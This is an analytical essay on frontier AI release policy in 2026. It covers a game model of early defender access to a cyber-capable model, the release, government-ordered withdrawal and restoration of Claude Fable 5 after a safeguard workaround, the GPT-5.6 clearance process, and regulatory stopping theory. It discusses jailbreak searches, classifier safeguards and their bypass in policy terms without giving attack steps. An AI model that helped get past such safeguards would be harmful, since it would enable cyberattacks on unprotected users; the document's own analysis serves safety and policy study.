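*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different formal account, in which everyone knows what the model can do. A lab first chooses how many weeks to give a defender exclusive access to a new model. It can also release the model to the defender and an attacker at once, or keep it from both. The two then race over the same software flaws for up to 48 weeks.

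The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually, and it takes nine weeks to reach them all. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study it to learn where the flaw was. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes a patch as a roadmap to the flaw, which attackers can use against unpatched systems.

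Each side can attempt one step a week. Finding, writing and testing succeed with a probability that depends on the side's AI model, and shipping a finished patch always works. Once the attacker has an exploit, each attack does damage in proportion to the share of users who are still unprotected. The lab's payoff is

defender's welfare − cost of delay per week × weeks the attacker has to wait.

The defender's welfare is the sum of the damage and the cost of its own work, counted as a negative. Landolt and colleagues work backward from the last week to find each side's best strategy, then choose the window that gives the lab the highest payoff.

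A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. With the estimated weekly probabilities for Mythos Preview, an attacker needs an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks, to find one flaw and write an exploit. The next table applies the same calculation to each way of releasing the model. It assumes that both sides already have Opus 4.6 and leaves out the attacker's option of studying a patch.

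| Who has Mythos Preview | Weeks to an exploit | Weeks to a shipped patch | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 | 13.2 | attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 | 10.2 | attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 | 10.2 | defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up both, but doubles the attacker's lead. Users still take nine weeks to install the patch, so more of them are unprotected when the exploit arrives earlier. The defender's welfare therefore depends mainly on the gap between the two sides' capabilities, not on their shared level. In the full game, moving both sides from OpenAI's older GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and improves the defender's welfare only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22. If only the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker stays with Opus 4.6, the defender's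 welfare rises to −9.47.

The attacker has a shorter path than the defender but does not always finish first. With the estimates for GPT-4o, the defender would ship a patch in about 35 weeks, while the attacker would need 39 to write an exploit. The attacker's lead on a single flaw also depends on newer models being much better at writing exploits. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly chance of writing an exploit rose from 14% to 26%, while the chance of writing a patch rose only from 24% to 31%.

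### How long the window should be

The best window for Mythos Preview is 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two. Counted from April 7, these windows would have ended on June 30 and September 22. The 24-week window reduces the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 when the model is released to everyone at once.

To allow for uncertainty, Landolt and colleagues varied the capabilities at random and solved the one-flaw game 150 times for each of four steps from one model to the next. Early access for defenders was best in 80% to 95% of cases. It did best for the step to Mythos Preview, where the best window was usually between 9 and 15 weeks.

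Those percentages reflect only uncertainty about the models' capabilities. The cost of delay is not based on real data. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and chose 0.05, one of those at which a limited window could beat both immediate release and no release. For Mythos, early access remained best at every cost they tried, but the length of the window changed.

The estimates of capability are also uncertain. Nobody has measured the weekly chance that a team using Mythos Preview will write an exploit. Landolt and colleagues had one language model, GPT-5.1, estimate it from benchmark scores and system cards while playing five different experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Because the five simulated experts used the same evidence and may make the same mistakes, the differences between their answers probably understate the uncertainty.

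The game has at most three flaws, while Glasswing's partners found more than ten thousand and had many teams working on them in parallel. It also assumes that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got and that the lab counts all of the defender's losses as its own. Landolt and colleagues point out that a real company has its own reasons to avoid delay and may choose too short a window.

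The game differs most from Anthropic's decision in how the window ends. In the game, it closes on a date fixed in advance, and attackers then get the full model without safeguards. Anthropic set no date and said it would release models this capable to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. The game therefore supports giving defenders a head start, but it cannot show whether Anthropic's safeguards were worth waiting for.

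### Defenders outside the program

Early access helps only if defenders use it in time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) counts early access as successful if the chosen defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers get a similar capability elsewhere and before the model becomes public.

Suppose defenders take three months on average and attackers nine, which is the middle of Anthropic's estimate of 6 to 12 months for rival companies to catch up. If both times follow an exponential distribution, the chance of success with a window of τ months is

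[μ ÷ (μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)],

where μ = 1/3 and λ = 1/9 are the monthly rates at which defenders and attackers finish. A three-month window succeeds 55% of the time, a six-month window 70%, and a twelve-month window 75%. No window can do better than 75%, because attackers sometimes get the capability first. If defenders took half as long, a six-month window would succeed 85% of the time. Helping partners fix software faster can therefore do more than giving them more time.

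Keeping a model from the public also keeps it from most defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* shows that if sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than the excluded defenders do, restriction gives those attackers an advantage in access. By June, about 200 organizations had Mythos Preview or were about to get it, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools.

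Those without access could still use weaker models. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code, where they did not have to wait for volunteer maintainers. Restricting access works best against opportunistic attackers, who depend on easy access. A well-funded group can look for another model or try to steal Mythos Preview.

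## Claude Fable 5: released, withdrawn and restored

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 as a hosted model, having judged its safeguards strong enough to offer a model as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone. Three days later it shut the model down for all customers because of a US government order, and it restored the model on July 1. The episode is a good test of whether releasing a hosted model is as final as it is in most stopping models.

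### What Anthropic knew before the release

Anthropic launched two products built on the same model. Claude Mythos 5 went to Project Glasswing partners with its cyber safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation (training a competing model on Fable 5's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

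The company wrote that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without its safeguards. The safety of the release therefore depended on how hard the safeguards were to bypass. Testers mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behavior. Outsiders competing for rewards spent over 1,000 hours without finding one, though the UK's AISI made progress toward one in a brief test.

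Testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours does not rule out many discoveries after release. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant hourly rate, this result rules out rates above 3 per 1,000 hours with 95% confidence, because at that rate the chance of finding none is e⁻³, or 5%. But a rate of 3 per 1,000 hours would still mean an average of 30 discoveries in the first 10,000 hours of attempts after release, and people could quickly spend that many hours trying to jailbreak a popular model.

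Anthropic expected people to find some jailbreaks. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, it aimed to make them narrow or difficult to develop and to catch attacks by monitoring. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks afterwards, though some customers disliked this. The release decision thus relied partly on evidence that Anthropic would gather only after release.

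### Three days in public

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11 | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have found a way around a Fable 5 safeguard |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspends both for all customers |
| June 26 | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations |
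| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the order |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). After Amazon's call, officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic says officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes. The order arrived at about 5:20 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

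The order applied only to foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access.

### How dangerous was the flaw?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that administration officials believed the workaround gave access to Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. White House adviser David Sacks said that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the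 model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Fortune (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials had given no details and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic studied Amazon's report and concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. Fable 5 had found several software flaws and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit one. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

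If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep this ability from attackers. But the workaround was also evidence about the safeguards as a whole, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often strong safeguards have such gaps. Suppose people soon find a minor workaround for 80% of models with strong safeguards and 95% of models with weak ones. A developer that was 95% sure its safeguards were strong (odds of 19 to 1) should still be 94% sure (16 to 1) after one is found. If people find a universal jailbreak for 2% of models with strong safeguards and 50% of models with weak ones, finding one would divide the original odds by 25 and leave the developer only 43% sure.

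The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, replied in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* that Anthropic itself had judged the version without safeguards too risky to release publicly. If people could easily bypass the safeguards, Fable 5 might pose much the same danger. This counters the claim that the model was harmless in itself, but the argument depends on how easily people could bypass the safeguards.

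The available evidence suggests the safeguards were hard to bypass. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It also reported that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

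Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from people it chose to consult, and officials could not have checked all of it on June 12. Anthropic told them that day that other models could do the same, but testing that claim takes time. This uncertainty was a better reason for a pause of a few days than for an 18-day pause.

### Restoring the model with a stricter classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how much more often.

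A classifier makes a small release decision for each request, with its own cutoff. Suppose that answering a harmless request gains 1 and answering a harmful one loses 999. Refusing is then better whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 1,000, so most of the requests the classifier blocks may be harmless. If Opus 4.8 can safely provide 80% of the value, blocking a harmless request loses only 0.2, and the best cutoff falls to about 1 in 5,000. A good substitute therefore reduces the loss from blocking requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls blocking such requests a safety margin, and it had set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

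A developer can reduce interventions in harmless requests as it learns which requests are harmless. In September, the classifiers for the next version, Fable 5.1, were due to intervene in 85% fewer medical or biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That figure does not cover the coding requests that the June classifier affected.

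### What Anthropic could and could not undo

Because Anthropic had not released Fable 5's weights, it was able to shut off the model within hours of the order and later restore it worldwide. Nobody could use the model for a new attack while it was offline.

The shutdown could not reverse harm already done. Anthropic said on June 12 that it knew of no harmful result from a jailbreak of Fable 5. But a company may not notice for months that someone has broken into its network, so three days without reports of harm are weak evidence that none occurred. The 30-day record of requests could help Anthropic find earlier misuse.

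Withdrawing a model also leaves users with any software flaws they have already found with it, and competitors can keep training on answers they have saved. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that the order was linked to concern about Chinese access to Mythos, which could have allowed China to copy the model by distillation. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* notes that, in a separate case, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges. A good enough copy would give a hosted release some of the permanence of publishing the weights.

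Customers who had begun to depend on Fable 5 suddenly lost it, although Anthropic's other models stayed available. Three days is too short for customers to become very dependent on a model. After a year, many companies would have built products around it, and the same shutdown would have done them far more harm. Glasswing's defenders went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and some for longer.

The shutdown also damaged trust. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, argues that the damage "cannot be undone" because potential customers learned that it might be unwise to rely on American frontier models for anything essential. More companies were considering open models instead, so withdrawing a hosted model may push some customers toward models that are harder to control.

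### How withdrawal changes the cutoff

In the running example, releasing a safe model is worth 1 and releasing an unsafe one costs 9. Suppose that withdrawal limits the cost to 1. With belief p that the model is safe, release is worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1.

The cutoff falls from 90% to 50%. A developer that is 70% sure its model is safe should not release it if the release is permanent, but releasing it gains 0.4 on average if the developer can withdraw it at so small a loss.

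This result requires someone to notice the harm quickly. Suppose an unsafe model does harm worth 1 each month for nine months.

| When the developer withdraws an unsafe model | Harm done | Cutoff for release |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 1 | 50% |
| After 3 months | 3 | 75% |
| After 6 months | 6 | 86% |
| Never | 9 | 90% |

If all the harm comes at once, as in a single cyberattack, the cutoff stays at 90% however fast the developer reacts. If the developer notices the problem after one month in half of cases and never in the other half, the average harm is 5 and the cutoff is 83%.

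Mistaken withdrawals raise the cutoff too. If the developer also withdraws one safe model in five before it has done any good, the expected gain from a safe model falls to 0.8. The cutoff is then 1/1.8, or 56%, even if the harm from an unsafe model is limited to 1.

The warning about Fable 5 came from researchers looking for weaknesses, before anyone had reported harm. Such warnings are the most useful evidence after release because a developer can act on them before damage occurs. Anthropic later opened a program for researchers to report new jailbreaks and said it would monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

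### A model with approval and withdrawal

Henry and Ottaviani's model of drug approval treats approval as final. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) adds a second phase, in which the product is on the market and a regulator or the company can still withdraw it. Testing before release costs money but harms nobody. Evidence is free once the product is released, but an unsafe product does harm until it is withdrawn.

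Someone who bore all the costs and benefits would set three standards. They would give up testing at a low belief, release the product at a high one, and withdraw it if the belief later fell to a level in between. The withdrawal standard, in odds, follows from the solution in Henry and colleagues' appendix:

withdrawal odds = cutoff odds × k/(1 + k).

The number k is smaller when evidence arrives faster relative to the discount rate. With the values from the section on drug approval, where k was 0.1 and the cutoff odds were 9 to 1, the withdrawal odds are 0.82 to 1, a belief of 45%.

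At any belief between 45% and 90%, the product does more harm than good on average, yet the owner keeps it on the market because withdrawal is final in this model and continued use may produce evidence that the product is safe after all. The value of waiting applies again, but here it delays a product's withdrawal instead of its release.

The next table shows the model's solution for an owner who pays 0.1 a year for testing, with the same discount rate and speed of evidence as in the drug example.

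| Standard | If release is final | If the owner can withdraw and evidence arrives as fast as before release | If the owner can withdraw but evidence arrives a tenth as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up testing | 25% | 19% | 25% |
| Release | 98% | 91% | 97.5% |
| Withdraw | – | 45% | 78% |

When evidence arrives quickly, an owner who can withdraw the product releases it once they are 91% sure it is safe, instead of 98%. An unsafe product then causes average harm of about 2 instead of 9, but the owner mistakenly withdraws about 8% of safe products. When evidence arrives slowly, the right to withdraw barely changes the release standard.

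The owner still tests far beyond the point at which release would be worthwhile, because tests before release reveal danger without harming anyone. A lower cutoff alone therefore doesn't justify releasing a model that further testing could easily check.

### Approval, withdrawal orders and liability

A company's incentives usually differ from those of this single owner. In the model, the company earns the same profit each year whether the product is safe or not, so without rules it would release the product at once and never withdraw it. Henry and colleagues compare three remedies. A court can make the company pay for harm (liability), a regulator can order the product off the market, or a regulator can control both approval and withdrawal.

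The best choice depends on how much of a safe product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If the company captures all of it, liability for the full harm is enough, because the company then faces the same gains and losses as society.

If others receive part of the benefit, full liability makes the company too cautious. Suppose a company receives only half the benefit of a safe product, 0.5, but would lose 9 on an unsafe one. Its cutoff is 18 to 1, or 95%, instead of 90%. Reducing its loss to 4.5 brings the cutoff back to 90%, but the company then has half as much at stake and the same testing costs, so it tests too little. Henry and colleagues prove that the best level of liability is below the full harm, and that even then the company abandons some products too early and releases others too early.

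A regulator can order withdrawal at the same belief about the product at which a company facing liability would have withdrawn it voluntarily. The company then keeps its profit until the order comes, so it is slower to give up on testing before release. But if testing is cheap, it also releases the product sooner than it would under liability.

Even when the regulator controls both approval and withdrawal, the company decides when to give up testing. A company that captures most of the benefit keeps testing poor products for too long, because it would not bear the harm if one were approved. The best policy then uses the single owner's standards for approval and withdrawal, and adds some liability to discourage this excess testing. When most of the benefit goes to others, companies give up too soon, so the regulator should drop liability and make both standards more lenient.

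Henry and colleagues use this result to interpret existing rules. Drugs bring large public health benefits and their makers rarely face liability in practice, whereas aircraft makers face a lighter approval process and a greater threat of lawsuits. Boeing's 737 MAX took 394 days to go from its first flight to certification. The US government grounded it only after a second fatal crash, so the power to withdraw a product does not guarantee that it will be withdrawn in time.

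A capable AI model can also bring large benefits that its developer doesn't capture. By this reasoning, such benefits favor lenient approval without liability. But the argument assumes that a regulator has set sensible standards and can act on bad news quickly, and it is weaker for sudden disasters. Henry and colleagues note that if the harm has already happened by the time anyone sees it, liability gives the company no reason to withdraw the product, so a regulator has to order the withdrawal.

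*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) describes a further problem for the regulator. Developers disagree about the risks, and the regulator cannot observe what they expect, so a tax on harm fails to produce the best outcome. Under the paper's solution, the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a trial in a controlled setting, then uses the trial's results to decide on public release or withdrawal. Differing beliefs were also central to the dispute over Fable 5, in which Anthropic and the government interpreted the same finding in opposite ways.

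### A suspension that can end

Fable 5's return does not fit the assumption that withdrawal is final. If a developer could suspend and restore a model without any loss, and learn just as much from tests while it was offline, it should suspend the model whenever the developer's belief fell below 90% and restore it once that belief rose above 90%, much as the public in *Slow persuasion* can change course at any moment. The developer would have no reason to accept expected harm for evidence it could get safely.

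A real suspension disrupts customers' work and damages their trust, so it is justified only when belief in the model's safety falls to some point below 90%. The more customers depend on a model, the stronger the evidence of danger should be before anyone suspends it. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies a similar problem, in which important evidence appears only after an activity has begun and stopping it is disruptive. It works out when a regulator should commit in advance not to reopen its decision.

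In the earlier example, the developer was still 94% sure of its safeguards after the minor workaround, too sure to justify a suspension even if it had no downside. After the universal jailbreak it was 43% sure, which was low enough to justify permanent withdrawal in the version where evidence arrives quickly. An agreed standard for telling the two cases apart would have been useful in June, when the company and the government had a few hours to agree on how serious the finding was.

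Anthropic has since begun drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the June workaround would score low on the first measure. Anthropic has promised to start countermeasures immediately in the most severe cases, but the proposal sets no score at which a developer should take a model offline.

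## GPT-5.6: a release that waited for government clearance

OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models on June 26, 2026, but only for about 20 companies, because the White House had asked it to limit the release. It made them generally available on July 9, eight days after Fable 5 came back online. Officials had intervened with Fable 5 after its release. The GPT-5.6 request was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.

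### A voluntary order

The request came three weeks after President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the benchmark to decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

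The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing these models. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners with officials. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). This part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

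The benchmark determines which models the government may review. The order sets no standard that a model must meet before release.

### Twenty approved customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the launch. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

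OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials names and received feedback on them.

OpenAI complied with the government clearance process but objected to it. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. It called the preview a short-term step and the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

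### What is public about the tests

OpenAI reported that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and produced some of the building blocks of an exploit. Sol did not produce a complete working exploit on its own, so OpenAI placed it below "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI also reported using over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. During the preview, it wanted to learn whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work.

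CAISI, the government center that also tested Fable 5's safeguards, did the official testing. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CAISI had also done a cyber evaluation of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, according to that model's system card, but holding general release until officials finished was new.

The government published no standard for clearing GPT-5.6, and its classified benchmark was not due until August. Nobody outside the process could tell which results would have kept the model in preview. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the United States had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Other critics pointed out that a company denied access to the market would have no way to appeal.

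### Did the government hold the decision?

After Axios reported that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release were up to the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, by contrast, describes a release on the government's schedule.

Both descriptions can be right, because a voluntary request can work much like a rule. OpenAI had the legal right to release the model, but two weeks before the preview it had seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic's newest models off the market. It waited 13 days for general release. Suppose that ignoring the request risked a similar order, which would take GPT-5.6 offline for 18 days, as happened to Fable 5. If only lost sales mattered and the preview earned nothing, waiting would be better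 when the chance of such an order was above 13/18, or 72%. If an order also damaged customers' trust, and that damage was as bad as another 50 days of lost sales, the threshold would fall to 13/68, or 19%.

### Closest to drug approval after 1938

In practice, the government could ask for more evidence and had not committed itself to a standard. The episode is therefore most like the second of Henry and Ottaviani's three regimes, which followed the 1938 drug law. In the first regime, before 1938, a company could present its evidence once and force a decision. In the third, after 1962, they argue that the regulator could commit itself to a standard before testing began.

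Their theory predicts that a government in this position will be strict and that companies will be less willing to test. In the drug example, the approval standard was 99% instead of 90%, and the company gave up at 23% instead of 13%.

The effect on a developer depends on how promising its model looks at the start. With a starting belief of 50%, the chance of reaching 99% before falling to 23% is (50 − 23)/(99 − 23), or 36%. With a starting belief of 90%, the chance is 88%. A strict standard therefore mainly discourages work on doubtful models, while the developer of a promising model still has good reason to continue.

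OpenAI's conduct fits this prediction. It rated the model below its own highest danger level, and it kept testing and cooperating until the government was satisfied. But we can't tell from one successful release how many doubtful models developers would drop, because the public may never hear about them.

The evidence that the government was strict is mixed. It imposed tighter limits than OpenAI had expected, but its review may have added little to the delay OpenAI already expected. OpenAI was already planning two more weeks of testing by human experts, and chief executive Sam Altman had told staff he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks" after the preview, which is about when it came.

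A real government may also be less strict than the one in the theory. CAISI did some of the testing itself, whereas the theory's regulator spends no resources on gathering evidence. Delay conflicts with the administration's aim of promoting American AI. The review may also have led OpenAI to change the model or its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* quotes Altman as saying that the company made "many changes" after discussions with officials. If those changes improved safety, they could have justified release under the same standard.

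### What a 30-day limit does

A time limit on the review restrains a government that has not committed to a standard, because the government cannot wait for evidence that would take longer than the limit to collect.

Suppose the government has the payoffs and tests from the opening section and loses 0.05 with each round of delay. Two rounds fit into 30 days, and at the end it must either clear the model or block it for good. With no rounds left, it clears any model above the 90% cutoff. With one round left and odds of O to 1 that the model is safe, clearing it now is worth

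(O − 9)/(O + 1),

while testing once more, and clearing it only if it passes, is worth

(0.8 × O − 3.6)/(O + 1) − 0.05.

These are equal at odds of 21.4 to 1, or a probability of 95.5%. Working back one more round gives the standard at the start of the review.

| Rounds of testing left | Belief at which the government clears the model immediately |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 95.5% |
| Two | 96.9% |
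| No limit | Over 97% |

The standard falls as time runs out, so a developer with a borderline model would want the review to have as few rounds as possible, and could arrange this by handing the model over late. Officials would want it early, but an early version may differ from the one customers get. In August, officials encouraged companies to share versions as close to release as possible, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems they reveal.

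The 30-day limit helps only if officials keep to it. They reviewed GPT-5.6 before the framework existed, and they continued testing after partners had the model. Under the order, the government's 30 days end before partners receive the model.

### A framework that few people have seen

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete but did not publish it. The threshold for covered models is classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

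The next day, officials went over the framework with companies at the White House. Sources briefed on those meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly (*Scoop*, 2026). Officials from several parts of the government carry out the review. During the review, employees have limited access to the model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it.

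Officials did not let companies photograph the document. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting found that by September, companies were relying largely on memory and still did not know who would review their models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

The framework excludes open models. A developer that expected a difficult review could avoid it by publishing the model's weights, the only kind of release that nobody can undo. Most leading developers earn money by keeping their weights private, so few are likely to publish them just to avoid a 30-day review. But the framework gives a company that already planned to publish its weights no reason to let the government test the model first.

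OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, came out on September 3. It was the company's first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests. A limited group of organizations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The most powerful cyber capabilities remained limited to trusted testers.

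Astra was more dangerous than GPT-5.6 by OpenAI's measure, yet its planned partner stage was shorter. Most of Astra's testing may have come before that stage, so a shorter stage does not mean it was tested less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against misuse, monitoring of the model's behavior while it uses tools, and jailbreak testing by people inside and outside the company. It does not mention a government review, but one could have taken place without an announcement.

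### Auditors by December, standards by January

On September 29, President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to do.

| Deadline | Commitment |
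|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent directors who check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

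The White House says the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls address models acting outside their task, whereas the government worried mainly that people might use GPT-5.6 for cyberattacks.

None of the five commitments makes a release depend on the auditors' findings. The auditors have no set finish date, and the companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. The auditors work for the companies they check. To affect when a developer stops testing, an auditor would need the same early access to results and the same influence as a clinical trial's monitoring board.

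The minimum standards could still be useful for release decisions. If each company wrote down before testing what its controls had to achieve, an auditor could compare the results with that standard. The auditor would have much less to check if the company could revise the standard after seeing the results.

### What a published standard would change

Secrecy can discourage developers even when the government's actual standard is lenient. Suppose that preparing a doubtful model for review costs 0.3 and that clearance is worth 1. The model has a 60% chance of meeting a lenient standard and a 20% chance of meeting a strict one. A developer that knew the standard was lenient would expect to gain 0.3 and would continue. If it thought there was an 80% chance that the standard was strict, its chance of clearance would be

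0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 28%,

and it would give up. If the standard really was strict, publishing it would save hopeful developers from spending 0.3 on a review they would probably fail.

A developer can also opt out of a voluntary review altogether. Semafor reports concern in the industry that companies left out of the August briefing may not volunteer, because they know too little about what the review involves. The government would then lose evidence about the companies it knows least about.

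If the government published its standard, a company that cares only about clearance would stop testing once it met that standard. The government should therefore set the standard above its own cutoff, as the regulator that commits in advance does in the drug example. It would also need to keep the test tasks secret so that developers could not train their models on them. It could still publish the kinds of harm it tests for, the error rates it accepts and how long safeguards must withstand attack. Similarly, the organizers of a clinical trial fix the stopping limits in advance, while the monitoring board keeps the interim results confidential.

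Officials could still ask for more tests after a model met the published standard. But the developer could then show that the government had changed its demands, which OpenAI could not do in June.

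## Anthropic's pause of November 2026: waiting while rivals release

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. In November 2026, Anthropic announced voluntary delays while its competitors were free to continue. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on November 30 (Amodei, 2026). He calls a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers need to slow down. He also outlines a law that would impose a further delay on everyone.

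### Conditions and fixed periods

The delays apply to different stages of a model's life cycle. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and capabilities research is work to make future models more capable.

| Measure | What has to wait | When the wait ends | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | When Anthropic's misuse classifiers are good enough | Condition |
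| Internal limit | Full use of one frontier model by staff | After more testing and stronger monitoring | Condition |
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model | In January at the earliest, later if safety progress falls short | Fixed minimum, then a condition |
| 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model for capabilities research | After 14 days | Fixed period |
| Proposed legal wait | Use of a much stronger model to improve the next one | After 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it | Fixed period |

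Anthropic's release pause has no end date, and its separate training delay means that it will start training the next model in January at the earliest. Some news reports confuse the two. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treats them as a single six-week delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a delay in training under a headline about a release. A reader of either report might expect a new model in January.

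The training delay is meant to reduce the risks as well as reveal them, like the wait for safeguards and repairs with Mythos Preview. Anthropic wanted time to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Nolan reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

### What a fixed period achieves

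A fixed period looks like a poor stopping rule. Like the fixed samples that Wald's test replaced, it lasts too long when the results are clear and ends too soon when they are not. If a developer intends to use its model on day 15 whatever happens, nothing it learns in the first 14 days can affect the decision.

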